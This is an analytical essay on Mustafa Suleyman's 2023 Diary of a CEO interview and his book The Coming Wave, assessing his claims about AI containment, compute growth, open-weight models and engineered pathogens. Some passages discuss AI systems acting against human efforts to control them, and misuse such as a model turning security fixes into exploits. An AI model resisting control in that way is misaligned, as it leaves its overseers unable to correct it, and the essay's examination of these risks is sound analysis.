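# Mustafa Suleyman's 2023 interview on The Diary of a CEO and The Coming Wave

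## What was the interview, and where did it fit in the podcast's 2023 coverage of AI?

On 4 September 2023 the British podcast The Diary of a CEO released an interview with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, about whether anyone can keep artificial intelligence and engineered biology under control. It runs for about 1 hour 46 minutes. Suleyman was then head of Inflection AI, a Silicon Valley start-up, and his book *The Coming Wave*, co-written with the writer and publisher Michael Bhaskar, went on sale in the United States the next day. The episode was part of a book tour. The Guardian had published an interview with him two days earlier, and The Economist released a filmed conversation between him and the historian Yuval Noah Harari ten days later.

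Suleyman came to AI from charity and policy work rather than science or engineering. Born in London in 1984 to a Syrian taxi driver and an English nurse, he dropped out of a philosophy and theology degree at Oxford at 19, helped start a telephone counselling service for young Muslims, and worked on human rights policy for the Mayor of London. In 2010 he co-founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis, whom he had known since school. Google bought the company in 2014 for about £400 million. Suleyman ran its applied work, which included software for NHS hospitals and a system that cut the energy used to cool Google's data centres by up to 40%. In August 2019 DeepMind put him on leave after employees accused him of bullying, and hired an outside lawyer to investigate. He then moved to a post at Google, left in January 2022, and two months later co-founded Inflection with Reid Hoffman, the co-founder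 of LinkedIn.

Inflection's product was Pi, a chatbot built for friendly conversation and emotional support, which it launched in May 2023. The episode notes, The Diary Of CEO's *Google's DeepMind Co-founder* (2023), put the company's value at $4 billion, and Suleyman said in the interview that it had spent about $1.3 billion on a single computer for training its models. So he was warning about a race in which he was also a well-funded runner, and the host came back to that more than once. (He left for Microsoft in March 2024.)

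The "coming wave" is a cluster of technologies centred on AI and synthetic biology. In *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman and Bhaskar define synthetic biology as the ability to design and engineer new organisms or redesign existing biological systems. They argue that technologies tend to spread widely and have effects nobody can predict or control, which they call the containment problem. They expect this wave to be harder to contain than earlier ones because it lets small actors have large effects, improves very fast, serves almost any purpose ("omni-use"), and can in some cases act without human direction. Going without these technologies might also end in disaster, so they look for a narrow path between openness and closure. The book's glossary defines containment as the ability to monitor, curtail, control and potentially even close down technologies. This is much broader than a ban, and knowing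 the definition makes much of the interview easier to understand.

Suleyman's main example of a technology spreading was what are now called open-weight AI models, though he used the looser term "open source". A model's weights are a very large collection of numbers, set during training, that determine what the model does. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can watch how customers use the model and cut them off, but it loses that control if it publishes the weights, because anyone with suitable hardware can then download the model, run it and alter it. Suleyman pointed out that GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, already had freely available equivalents some 60 to 70 times smaller, and so cheaper to run.

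### The podcast and its host

Steven Bartlett, who made his name with the social media marketing company Social Chain, started The Diary of a CEO in 2017 as a show about entrepreneurship. He has also been an investor on the BBC programme Dragons' Den since 2021, and Penguin lists a bestselling book of his own from August 2023. In the summer of that year the podcast put out full-length interviews on Mondays and Thursdays, most of them between one and two hours long, and a short extract from an old episode on Fridays. Bartlett also publishes the interviews on YouTube. At the end of each one the guest answers a question that the previous guest has left, without knowing who would get it. (Suleyman had to name the place he considered most sacred, and chose Windermere.)

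The podcast's dated audience figures come from more than a year after Suleyman's interview and do not show how many people heard it. In December 2024 the BBC's *Steven Bartlett sharing harmful health misinformation in Diary of CEO podcast* reported that the YouTube channel had seven million subscribers and 15 million monthly views, up from nine million views before the show turned towards health the previous year. The same month UnHerd (2024) reported that the podcast was the second most popular on Spotify in the UK that year and the fifth in the world.

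### The conversation

The quotations here follow *AI is becoming more dangerous*, a machine-generated transcript from the software company Fireflies.ai. The transcript garbles some words and mixes up the speakers in the opening trailer. Its time stamps show the order of the conversation.

| Time | Subject | How Bartlett raised it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0:05 | Early DeepMind | Asked when Suleyman had felt "petrified" |
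| 0:13 | The urge to look away from bad news | Quoted chapter 1 |
| 0:16 | The containment problem | Summarised chapter 3 |
| 0:20 | The world of 2050 | Asked him to explain it to an Uber driver in Birmingham |
| 0:26 | Engineered pathogens | Asked what cheap DNA synthesis implies |
| 0:36 | Machines cleverer than people | Quoted chapter 4 and brought in his French bulldog |
| 0:54 | Autonomous technology | Quoted chapter 7 |
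| 1:04 | Why Suleyman builds AI at all | Asked directly |
| 1:06 | Whether regulation is enough | Cited chapter 13 |
| 1:15 | Measures for containment | Went through items from the book's ten steps |
| 1:20 | Incentives | Quoted chapter 8 |
| 1:34 | Daily life among AIs | Quoted page 284 |
| 1:37 | Success and failure | "What if we fail? And what if we succeed?" |

The episode's title, "AI Could Release A Deadly Virus", comes from its discussion of pathogens, but Suleyman's first answer about them, including the restrictions he would impose, takes only about three minutes. The trailer is more misleading than the title. In it, Bartlett asks what happens if we fail, and Suleyman's words "The really painful answer to that question" come next. In the interview, Suleyman says this when asked whether he is optimistic that countries will cooperate on AI, given that the incentives that have held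 back action on climate change also apply.

As the table suggests, Bartlett questioned Suleyman by reading his own book back to him. Keites (2022), in *Forking paths in successful lives*, a review for The Psychologist, noticed that Bartlett liked to open by asking guests which early hardship had made them who they were. With Suleyman he skipped that question and went almost straight to the book. He chose his passages shrewdly. Chapter 8 describes how money, status and national rivalry drive the technology forward, while chapter 13 insists that people must be able to contain it, so Bartlett kept asking why those forces would not defeat the hope of containment. He also acted out the incentives. Playing Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, he said that with two years left in office he would never slow down an industry expected to be worth $15 trillion. Playing a founder, he said he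 would respond to a heavy tax on AI by moving to Dubai. By the last half hour he was telling Suleyman outright that he could not see how someone so well informed could believe containment would happen.

Bartlett put real pressure on Suleyman over motives and politics, which drew out several concessions, but he mostly let technical claims pass. Suleyman said that the computation used to train leading models had grown tenfold every year for a decade, from 2 petaflops for DeepMind's Atari-playing system in 2013 (a petaflop, as he used the word, is a million billion calculations) to 10 billion petaflops for Inflection's largest model. Bartlett replied, "Lost me at two." These figures are consistent with each other, since growth by a factor of five billion in ten years is very nearly tenfold a year. But Suleyman also said that a quantum computer could do billions of operations "in a single computation"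 and would be billions of billions of times faster than today's machines. Known quantum algorithms offer large speed-ups only on particular kinds of problem, which a listener would not have learned from the exchange.

The published criticism of how Bartlett tests his guests' claims concerns medicine, not AI. The BBC checked 15 health episodes from April to November 2024 with four medical experts and counted an average of 14 harmful claims in each, many of which Bartlett had hardly challenged. One guest promoted a ketogenic diet as a cancer treatment. Another, the cardiologist Aseem Malhotra, called the Covid vaccine a net negative for society. Full Fact separately found two of his vaccine claims misleading in *Doctor makes misleading Covid vaccine claims on Diary of a CEO podcast*. Flight Studio, Bartlett's production company, replied that it researched guests thoroughly and offered them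 freedom of expression, that the show aired views its team did not necessarily share, and that the BBC had looked at a "limited proportion" of nearly 400 guests.

The reply has some merit. The BBC picked its 15 episodes out of 23 because they contained potentially harmful claims, so the average of 14 does not describe the health episodes as a whole, let alone the show. The investigation did not examine any AI interviews, and it covers a period that began seven months after Suleyman's. Its relevance here is modest, though I think any host without training in a field will struggle to catch a guest's factual errors in it.

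### The AI episodes of 2023 and after

Suleyman was the podcast's third guest in the summer of 2023 to discuss AI. The first was Mo Gawdat, a former chief business officer of Google X, Google's experimental projects arm. His interview was released on 1 June as The Diary Of CEO's *EMERGENCY EPISODE* (2023), and Bartlett introduced it as "probably the most important podcast episode I have ever recorded". The second was the philosopher and neuroscientist Sam Harris, whose episode was released on 7 August with a warning in its title that ChatGPT "Could Be The Start Of The End" (Metacast, *The Diary Of A CEO with Steven Bartlett*, 2023).

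The three AI interviews do not amount to a series. Metacast's listing and Black Country Radio's *The Diary Of A CEO with Steven Bartlett* (2023), a local station's copy of the podcast feed, together show 29 full-length episodes from Gawdat's to 7 September. Only these three have AI as their declared subject. The full episode before Suleyman's was about body language, and the one after it was about breathing through the mouth. None of the next dozen entries in an undated feed from The Diary Of A CEO is an AI interview, though one guest touched on AI and relationships. The podcast may have returned to the subject before the end of the year.

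Gawdat and Suleyman both traced the problem to competition, saying that companies and countries press on because they expect their rivals to, but they drew different conclusions. In the transcript published as The Singju Post's *Ex-Google Officer Finally Speaks Out On The Dangers Of AI!*, Gawdat called it inevitable that AI would not be stopped, that it would far surpass human intelligence, and that bad things would happen. He expected upheaval by 2025 or 2026 and feared people misusing the machines much more than the machines themselves, putting the chance of AI wiping out humanity of its own accord at about zero for at least the next 50 years. Suleyman, by contrast, saw no existential harm in the next decade or two and worried about what would come after 30 years. Gawdat wanted governments to tax AI businesses at 98%, to slow them down and to pay for the people they displaced, and he wanted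 everyone else to behave like "good parents" so that AI would learn decent values from them. Suleyman also favoured taxes, but he put more emphasis on states restricting who could get the most dangerous tools.

Gawdat made the bolder claims, and they have held up less well. He predicted furlough schemes for workers displaced by AI within a year, and none came. He also said that AI was already sentient "in every possible way" and would soon feel fear, which he defined as the judgement that a future moment is less safe than the present one. A program can make that comparison, but the definition does not address the disputed question of whether it feels anything when it does so. Bartlett did not object, and had earlier offered "alive" as the meaning of "sentient", which normally means able to feel.

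Bartlett raised the Dubai objection with Gawdat three months before he put it to Suleyman in September. Gawdat conceded the point, replying, "Did I ever say we have an answer to this?" Bartlett also told both men that he had asked a chatbot how AI might destroy humanity, and that it had answered that only another AI could stop it. He told Suleyman that he had not yet heard anyone lay out a blueprint for what to do.

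The podcast kept covering AI in later years, most clearly through Gawdat's repeat appearances. Fortune (2025) reported in August 2025 that he had returned to the show and called the idea that AI would create new jobs "100% crap". He appeared again on 1 June 2026, exactly three years after the emergency episode. According to Black Country Radio's *The Diary Of A CEO with Steven Bartlett* (2026), he argued that artificial general intelligence had already arrived, that 30% of jobs would disappear by 2027, and that the people in charge of AI were more dangerous than the technology. An undated listing from The Diary Of A CEO also includes an interview with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, on protecting humanity from AI's dangers.

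## Why did Suleyman say containment must be possible, and does the argument hold?

Near the end of the interview, when Bartlett expressed disbelief, Suleyman replied that he had never said containment was possible, only that it must be. His reasoning makes a good case for wanting containment but a much weaker case that anyone can achieve it. Suleyman himself supplied some of the best evidence against its feasibility.

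### The argument

Suleyman and Bhaskar start from what they see as a law of history: almost every foundational technology gets cheaper and easier to use, and then spreads widely. *Containment for AI* (Suleyman, 2024), an essay from the following January, gives two examples. Europe had one printing press in the 1440s and about 1,000 fifty years later. Carl Benz sold 69 cars in eight years, and there are now more than two billion internal combustion engines. The law is a little circular, since people tend to call a technology foundational because it spread, but the examples are real enough.

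*The Coming Wave* lists four features that make this wave harder to contain, each of which weakens a different kind of control. Asymmetry means small actors can have large effects, so missing even a few people could be disastrous. Hyper-evolution is very fast improvement, which leaves rules struggling to keep up. Omni-use means the same technology can be helpful or harmful, so a ban on the harmful use also hits the helpful one. Suleyman's example was software that can find a tumour in a chest X-ray or a target for an air strike. Autonomy means the technology can act without human direction, so controlling the people may not be enough.

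Incentives also work against containment. Countries fear falling behind their rivals, companies want profits, researchers publish their work openly, and scientists want to be first. Suleyman told Bartlett that the rivalry is a self-fulfilling prophecy, because everyone who thinks "if I don't do it, the other party is going to do it" ends up doing it. Yet he reasoned in much the same way that week when Rob Wiblin, interviewing him for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice, asked whether Inflection was speeding up a dangerous race. Suleyman replied that staying out would not make these models any less likely to appear. He may well be right about one company, but his own conduct shows how strong the incentives are.

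If nothing limits the spread of these technologies, small groups or even individuals end up with what Suleyman called "state-like powers". His main example of the harm they might do was an engineered pathogen. The Coming Wave argues that giving up the technologies is also dangerous, because stagnant societies tend to collapse, and that policing the technologies tightly enough could require mass surveillance. Its first chapter therefore ends with the claim that containment looks impossible but, for all our sakes, must be possible.

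### Pessimism aversion

Suleyman thought that many people refuse to follow this argument to its end. He called this "pessimism aversion", the tendency, especially among elites, to ignore or play down conclusions that seem too negative. The book's first chapter gives two examples. A few years after founding DeepMind, he warned a dozen technology founders and executives that AI might put large numbers of people out of work, and ended with a still from The Simpsons of townspeople carrying clubs and torches. His audience asked why this wasn't visible in economic indicators, said that AI would create new jobs, and moved on. Later, at a university seminar, a professor warned that one person might soon be able to start a catastrophic epidemic. People squirmed and quibbled, and then everyone, including Suleyman, went out to dinner.

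Pessimism aversion is a believable account of how people behave in meetings, but it cannot show that the frightening conclusion is correct. The question about economic indicators was fair. The chapter also lists the usual objections (change is gradual, this is another hype cycle, institutions are sturdy, earlier prophets of doom were wrong), then describes pessimism aversion as a gut refusal. That explains why someone might make the objections, but it doesn't answer them. A critic could just as easily say that people who build a technology overrate its importance, and Suleyman admits in the same chapter that he is biased on that question.

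### How fast AI grows and how fast it spreads

Suleyman's main evidence of hyper-evolution was that training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, rose 5-billion-fold, from 2 petaflops in 2013 to 10 billion petaflops in 2023. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, measured much slower growth. Between 2010 and May 2024, the compute used for models that ranked among the ten largest at their release grew about 5.3-fold a year. At that rate, compute would grow about 17-million-fold in ten years, nearly 300 times less than Suleyman's figure.

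The difference comes from his starting point. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates, except for Inflection's model, where the figure is Suleyman's.

| System | Year | Training compute (petaflops) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet, an image-recognition system | 2012 | 470 |
| DistBelief, a Google language model | 2013 | 2,600 |
| DeepMind's Atari system | 2013 | 2.8 |
| Inflection's largest model | 2023 | 10 billion |
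| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 20 billion |

Both of his numbers are plausible, but he compared a system that was tiny for 2013 with one that was near the top in 2023. Starting from DistBelief instead gives growth of about 4.6-fold a year, which fits the general trend. Language models taken alone grew faster, at about 9.5-fold a year from 2017 to 2024. Epoch AI attributes this to their starting small and catching up with the rest of the field. Growth among the largest language models slowed to about fivefold a year after mid-2020. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November 2026, still gives fivefold.

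The error matters more for forecasts than for the argument. Suleyman told Wiblin to expect models 1,000 times larger within three years, whereas fivefold growth a year would make them 125 times larger. That is still extremely fast. Over a decade, fivefold annual growth gives a factor of nearly ten million, compared with 32 under Moore's law, the old rule that computing power doubles every two years.

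A bigger problem is that growth in compute is poor evidence that AI will spread. Most of the growth comes from higher spending, and the cost of training a leading model has been rising about 3.5-fold a year, so it has become harder to build one. When Bartlett joked that Inflection's $1.3 billion computer would cost as much as an iPhone in a couple of years, Suleyman replied, "That's the problem. Everyone's going to have it." Since 2023, AI chips' performance per dollar has improved by about 49% a year. At that rate, the price of the same computing power would take about 35 years to fall from $1.3 billion to $1,000.

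Finished models spread much faster than the means of making them, so the shrinking of GPT-3 was the better example. The original had 175 billion parameters, or weights, so a version 60 to 70 times smaller would have between 2.5 and 3 billion, though Suleyman put it at 1.5 or 2 billion on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He explained there that shrinking a model greatly reduces the cost of running it but reduces the cost of training it much less. Cheaper running is enough for proliferation, because one organisation can pay for the training and publish the weights for everyone else to run.

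He also predicted that open models would stay two to three years behind the frontier for at least the next five years. The gap has been much smaller. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones on an index of general capability by an average of four months since January. The lag in cyber capabilities is somewhat longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October 2026, and the UK's AI Safety Institute at four to seven, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

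Suleyman therefore overstated how fast the largest models were growing and underestimated how fast their abilities would reach everyone else. The second mistake makes his worry more serious. A fairly clear case of asymmetry has also emerged. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 per attack, before users received the updates.

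### "Must be" and "is"

Suleyman's answers about whether containment will happen changed during the interview. According to the transcript in *AI is becoming more dangerous*, Bartlett asked after about 18 minutes whether people would manage to stop something so useful from being used in very bad ways. "I do think we will," Suleyman said, and went on to discuss nation states and regulation. At 33 minutes, asked to imagine looking back from 30 years ahead, he said he could not even think that we would fail.

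Suleyman had been arguing that governments should shut down research that makes viruses more transmissible, and that the pandemic should teach people how to handle other technologies. Bartlett asked whether they would. Suleyman, who had just said he was feeling angry, sad and pessimistic, replied at 1 hour 24 minutes that the odds were low. His answer was not quite a forecast about AI. It does not flatly contradict his claim that containment must be possible, because the two remarks answer different questions, but the change of mood is clear.

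Less than three minutes later, Suleyman claimed that he had not said containment is possible. In effect he had, because anyone who thinks we *will* do something must think we can.

Suppose a good future requires containment. Then if containment is impossible, so is a good future. But it doesn't follow that containment is possible, just as a patient's need for a kidney doesn't prove that there is a donor. When Bartlett asked why containment must be possible, Suleyman gave reasons for wanting it to be. Otherwise, he said, one would have to accept AI as the inevitable next stage of human evolution, or "it contains us".

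He seems to have meant something more practical, since he also said, "We have no choice but to work on this problem." That view is defensible because work on containment only helps if containment is achievable, so someone deciding whether to try can largely ignore the cases where it is hopeless. Let *p* be the chance that the work makes the difference between disaster and safety, *V* the value of avoiding disaster, and *C* the cost of the work. Trying is worthwhile if *p* × *V* is greater than *C*. When *V* is something like the survival of civilisation, trying can be worthwhile even if *p* is quite small.

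But *C* is also large. Suleyman wanted to restrict access to computing power, software and biological materials, and he expected small developers to be furious about it. *The Coming Wave* also warns that containment could lead to a surveillance state. Work on containment competes with preparing for its failure, such as by building better defences against cyberattacks and epidemics. So the practical version of the claim needs at least a rough estimate of *p*, and Suleyman did not give Bartlett one.

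How likely containment is depends on how much of it someone has in mind. The book's definition ranges from monitoring a technology to closing it down. Some monitoring is plainly possible, because companies already watch how customers use the models on their servers. But Suleyman told Bartlett that he wanted to cut the number of actors with access to the most dangerous systems "to an absolute minimum", which is far more ambitious. By January 2024 he was describing the aim as keeping technology safe and controlled, not stopping it, and calling containment a first step. It is easy to agree both that containment looks impossible and that it must be possible without noticing that the first claim is most convincing about strict containment and the second about looser forms.

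### The precedents

Suleyman offered some evidence that people can hold a technology back. Governments have banned CFCs (ozone-damaging gases once common in fridges and aerosols), lasers designed to blind people, and chemical and biological weapons. But AI has no obvious substitute, and he added that such bans have largely worked where cheaper or equally effective alternatives were available.

These bans also covered only particular products or uses, while the general technology kept spreading. People kept their fridges after the ban on CFCs, and lasers and industrial chemicals are still widely used. This is encouraging for banning particular uses of AI, but much less so for containing AI itself. Even narrow bans can fail, as the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty against such weapons.

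Nuclear weapons are a better precedent for stopping proliferation. Suleyman called the non-proliferation treaty "reasonably successful". Only nine states have the bomb, about three countries have given it up, and small groups that tried to get it have largely failed. Bartlett objected that uranium is expensive and hard to handle or store. Suleyman agreed, adding that nobody can download uranium-235 from the internet. He also accepted that within five years a child in a bedroom in Russia might be able to download an extremely harmful AI.

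This concession seriously weakens the comparison. Inspectors can look for uranium and the large plants that enrich it, whereas a trained model is a file that anyone can copy. AI does depend on advanced chips for training, which are scarce and physical, but controlling them does little to contain a model whose weights are already public. In his 2024 essay, Suleyman himself downgraded the nuclear case to "a very partial and uneasy exception". He cited the thousands of warheads still deployed, a long list of accidents and close calls, and nuclear material that went missing from a US government employee's car in 2017.

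Suleyman was even more pessimistic about international cooperation. He told Bartlett that "extreme compromise and consensus" had only ever come from catastrophe, such as the Second World War, or from the fear of mutual destruction. (The CFC ban followed neither, but it did not require extreme compromise because substitutes were available.) Bartlett replied that the fear of mutual destruction works with nine nuclear powers, but that far more people would have powerful AI. Suleyman said this was not inevitable, because containment is meant to keep the number of actors small.

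This answer is circular. Deep cooperation is easier with few actors, but keeping the number of actors small requires containment, which itself requires deep cooperation. The leading states might avoid this problem by acting early, while they and their companies still control the best models, but they have little time if open models are only months behind.

### Misuse and loss of control

Bartlett was often worried about an AI that nobody can control, rather than about people using AI to do harm. He compared it to a Rottweiler a thousand times bigger than its owner. Suleyman replied that people had already contained Rottweilers, along with gorillas, tigers, crocodiles, pandemic pathogens and nuclear weapons. But Bartlett was worried that AI would be cleverer than its keepers, and nothing on Suleyman's list is. Suleyman also contradicted part of the list half an hour later, when he said that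 we had proved we *cannot* contain pathogens.

Suleyman separated the two dangers much more clearly on the 80,000 Hours podcast, where he agreed that misuse was a concern for the next couple of years and that a model acting against human efforts to control it was more like ten years away. He said "ten years" meant the medium term, not a precise date, and gave a "nontrivial percentage" to some kind of existential threat over that period. He sounded less worried when he told Bartlett that he did not see existential harm in the next decade or two.

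Suleyman emphasized misuse partly for tactical reasons. He told Wiblin that talk of superintelligence had put off policymakers because they found it too speculative, and that national security officials responded better to talk of hostile people and groups. He also said that ten times as many people should be working on misalignment, the problem of AI systems pursuing goals that their makers did not intend. His public focus on misuse therefore does not reliably show how seriously he took misalignment.

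Misuse and loss of control call for different kinds of containment. Restricting powerful models to a few organizations should reduce misuse, but it does not help if one of them builds a system it cannot control. It also concentrates power, which Suleyman told Wiblin was an equally bad threat. Preventing loss of control means persuading the leading developers not to build certain abilities at all, which is why he calls for avoiding autonomy. There are fewer leading developers than potential misusers, but they also have the most to gain from building these abilities.

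### Shapiro's objection

Scott Shapiro (2023), a professor of law and philosophy at Yale, reviewed the book for The Guardian four days after the interview came out (*The Coming Wave by Mustafa Suleyman review*). He noticed that Suleyman expects AI to solve climate change, and asked why it could not solve containment too. Shapiro concluded that if the book's predictions are right, we can ignore its proposals, wait a few years, and ask ChatGPT-5, -6 or -7 what to do.

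The book's account of incentives suggests a good reply to Shapiro. AI might help with climate change by making clean energy and storage cheap, and people would then switch out of self-interest. Containment asks countries and companies to give up money and power, and even a brilliant plan would need their agreement. Timing is also a problem, since an AI capable enough to design the plan might arrive together with the dangers. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and containment remains unsolved. Still, Shapiro is partly right. Suleyman told Bartlett that AI already catches spam and card fraud and that people will want more AI for defence, so Suleyman cannot rule out its help with containment.

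Shapiro also thought that progress might stall, as it had in earlier "AI winters", and give society time to adapt. That was reasonable in 2023 but looks much weaker now, because training compute has kept growing fivefold a year. Another of his objections was that law and public opinion would slow the worst abuses, as in the case of the Chinese researcher who went to prison after announcing the birth of gene-edited twins in 2018. This kind of pressure works on people who announce what they have done, but it is much less likely to stop someone running a downloaded model in private.

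Finally, Shapiro complained that Suleyman wants costly measures against disasters that he admits are unlikely, when climate change is already happening. *The Coming Wave* answers that even a slim chance of a large enough disaster deserves urgent attention. On its own, that reasoning would justify almost any precaution. It is more persuasive alongside the book's claim that the risks accumulate as the technology gets cheaper and more powerful. For example, a 1% chance of catastrophe each year adds up to about 40% over 50 years. But the 1% is only an illustration, and the case for costly measures depends heavily on the real probability.

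## What did he say about engineered pathogens, and what does the evidence show?

Suleyman was roughly right about where the technology for engineering pathogens was heading, though he got some details wrong. In the best trial so far, AI gave beginners at most modest help in the laboratory. Its help to skilled groups is harder to measure and probably more worrying.

### The claims and the title

Suleyman told Bartlett that reading a genome now costs a millionth of what it did for the first one in 2000. He said people can increasingly write DNA as well as read it, and are starting to edit it so that fruit lasts longer or meat has more protein. When Bartlett asked what this might lead to, Suleyman said the "darkest scenario" was that people would experiment with pathogens and make them more transmissible or more lethal, by accident or on purpose.

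He expected the best AI tools to be able to create new pandemic pathogens "in a few years time". This was why he wanted the restrictions that he expected small developers to hate. He pointed out that nobody can buy anthrax over the internet, and thought that even well-meaning developers would have to put up with similar limits on AI.

*The Coming Wave* gives a more dramatic account in its first chapter, where a professor at a seminar described DNA synthesisers (machines that print DNA) that were getting cheaper and were small enough for a garage, and concluded that one person probably already had the capacity to kill a billion people. The book does not name the professor or show where the number came from. For comparison, the World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in the first two years of COVID-19. Making a dangerous virus would also not be enough to kill a billion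 people, since the virus would have to keep spreading while governments and scientists tried to stop it.

In his answer about pathogens, Suleyman talked about people misusing or mishandling tools, whereas the episode's title, "AI Could Release A Deadly Virus", describes AI releasing the virus itself. Bartlett came a little closer to the title when he imagined asking an AI for a virus that would kill only a certain number of people, "a nuclear bomb of viruses", which rival countries would then want too. But in his example a human still orders the weapon and decides to use it. Suleyman replied by talking about arms races and did not say whether an AI could design such a virus.

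### Checking his facts

The millionfold figure is about right. The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimates that the first draft of the human genome cost about $300 million worldwide and that sequencing a human genome cost about $500 in 2022, a 600,000-fold fall. But the cost of writing DNA has fallen much more slowly, and writing DNA matters more for making a pathogen.

Suleyman also said that no earlier technology had followed the precautionary principle, the rule that a risky activity should wait until there is good reason to think it safe. But in 1974 leading molecular biologists called for a voluntary halt to some genetic engineering experiments, and the halt lasted until scientists agreed on safety guidelines the following year at a conference at Asilomar, California. Suleyman's mistake made his proposal sound less achievable than it is.

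He said that foot-and-mouth disease escaped from a laboratory in the 1990s. He was probably thinking of August 2007, when the virus escaped from a site at Pirbright in Surrey that a research institute shared with a vaccine manufacturer. Investigators thought it had most likely escaped through leaking drains, and it reached cattle on nearby farms. It was an old strain used for vaccines, so the case is good evidence that pathogens can escape from secure laboratories, but not of how often anyone makes them more dangerous.

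The origin of COVID-19 is still disputed, so it cannot settle the argument either. A World Health Organization advisory group reported in June 2025 that the available evidence favoured a spillover from animals, but that it could not rule out a laboratory accident without data that China had not shared. In January 2025, the CIA had judged a laboratory origin more likely, with low confidence.

### Gain-of-function research

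Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. Much of it is uncontroversial, but work that makes pathogens more transmissible or lethal is disputed. Suleyman called for that work to be shut down. He argued that people cannot contain pathogens, so it is reckless to make more dangerous ones. His argument does not depend on AI, or on COVID-19 having come from a laboratory.

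Virologists who defend the research want to use it to predict how viruses will evolve, design vaccines and prepare countermeasures, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the United States should invest in safer facilities and better training instead of prohibiting research that helps to detect, prevent and treat illness. Martonicz (2026), in *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?*, reported that infectious disease experts had similar worries about being less ready for the next outbreak.

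Better facilities would make escapes rarer, but a single escape of a virus that spreads easily among people might be enough to cause a pandemic. It therefore matters a lot whether scientists could learn the same thing more safely. That varies by experiment, which is a reason to review borderline work case by case.

American policy has moved a long way towards Suleyman's position. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. The ban covers experiments that seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, and that could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making a biological agent more harmful or more transmissible, changing which hosts it infects, and recreating an extinct one. Scientists can still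 get federal funding for work that only might produce such an outcome, once an independent body has checked that the work falls outside the ban. Institutions that violate the policy can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the director of the National Institutes of Health called this the first explicit prohibition. Some people who wanted tighter rules fear that the policy's vague wording will complicate matters, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Their concern is reasonable because the policy explains "significant negative societal consequences" largely as a "substantially negative outcome", which leaves most of the judgement to reviewers. The policy gave funding agencies until 17 November to issue detailed guidance,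 and a suspension that began under a 2025 executive order stays in force until the guidance and the review system are in place.

The ban has two large gaps. First, it does not cover privately funded research at institutions that take no federal money, and according to the policy, stopping all such work would require legislation. Second, it generally exempts work done purely on computers, including using software to design new biological agents, although a White House group will monitor developments in AI and biology. The government has therefore acted on the laboratories Suleyman complained about, but this policy does very little to restrict the AI tools.

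### How much AI helps a beginner

The best public evidence on beginners comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a well-equipped laboratory in Massachusetts on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other half had the internet but no AI. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

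| Result | With AI | Internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell-culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed it, among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The first row, the main test, shows no benefit from AI. Only the last of the three differences in the table is statistically significant. But the AI group did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the trial and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit therefore looks more likely than none, and a very large one unlikely, for these people using these models. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

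The trial turned out to be too small to answer its main question. Its designers had assumed that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The study's conditions also differed from those of a real attack. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into one project, so the success rates probably overstate what a lone beginner could do. But the models are now well over a year old, and participants had only four hours of training in how to use them, so the study may understate how much AI could help. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

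### What developers say about their own models

Suleyman's forecast was about the best tools, which skilled people will use too. Developers' own risk ratings are more directly relevant to that forecast. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches "CB-1" if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and "CB-2" if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. The forecast of new pandemic pathogens corresponds roughly to CB-2.

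Anthropic judges that no Claude model has crossed that higher threshold, but it has become less certain. It placed Claude Mythos 5, from its most capable series, between the two thresholds. Anthropic called this a "much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It gave Mythos 5.1 the same rating, with some uncertainty. In September 2026 it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as reaching the lower threshold, and in November it judged that Mythos 5.2 was still below the higher one.

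A model can be rated as useful to people with basic training without contradicting the trial, which found no significant benefit for beginners. The trial tested models from a year earlier, could easily have missed a moderate effect, and used participants with less training than the people Anthropic has in mind. It also measured what people managed to do with a model, whereas a rating is a judgement about what a model could do.

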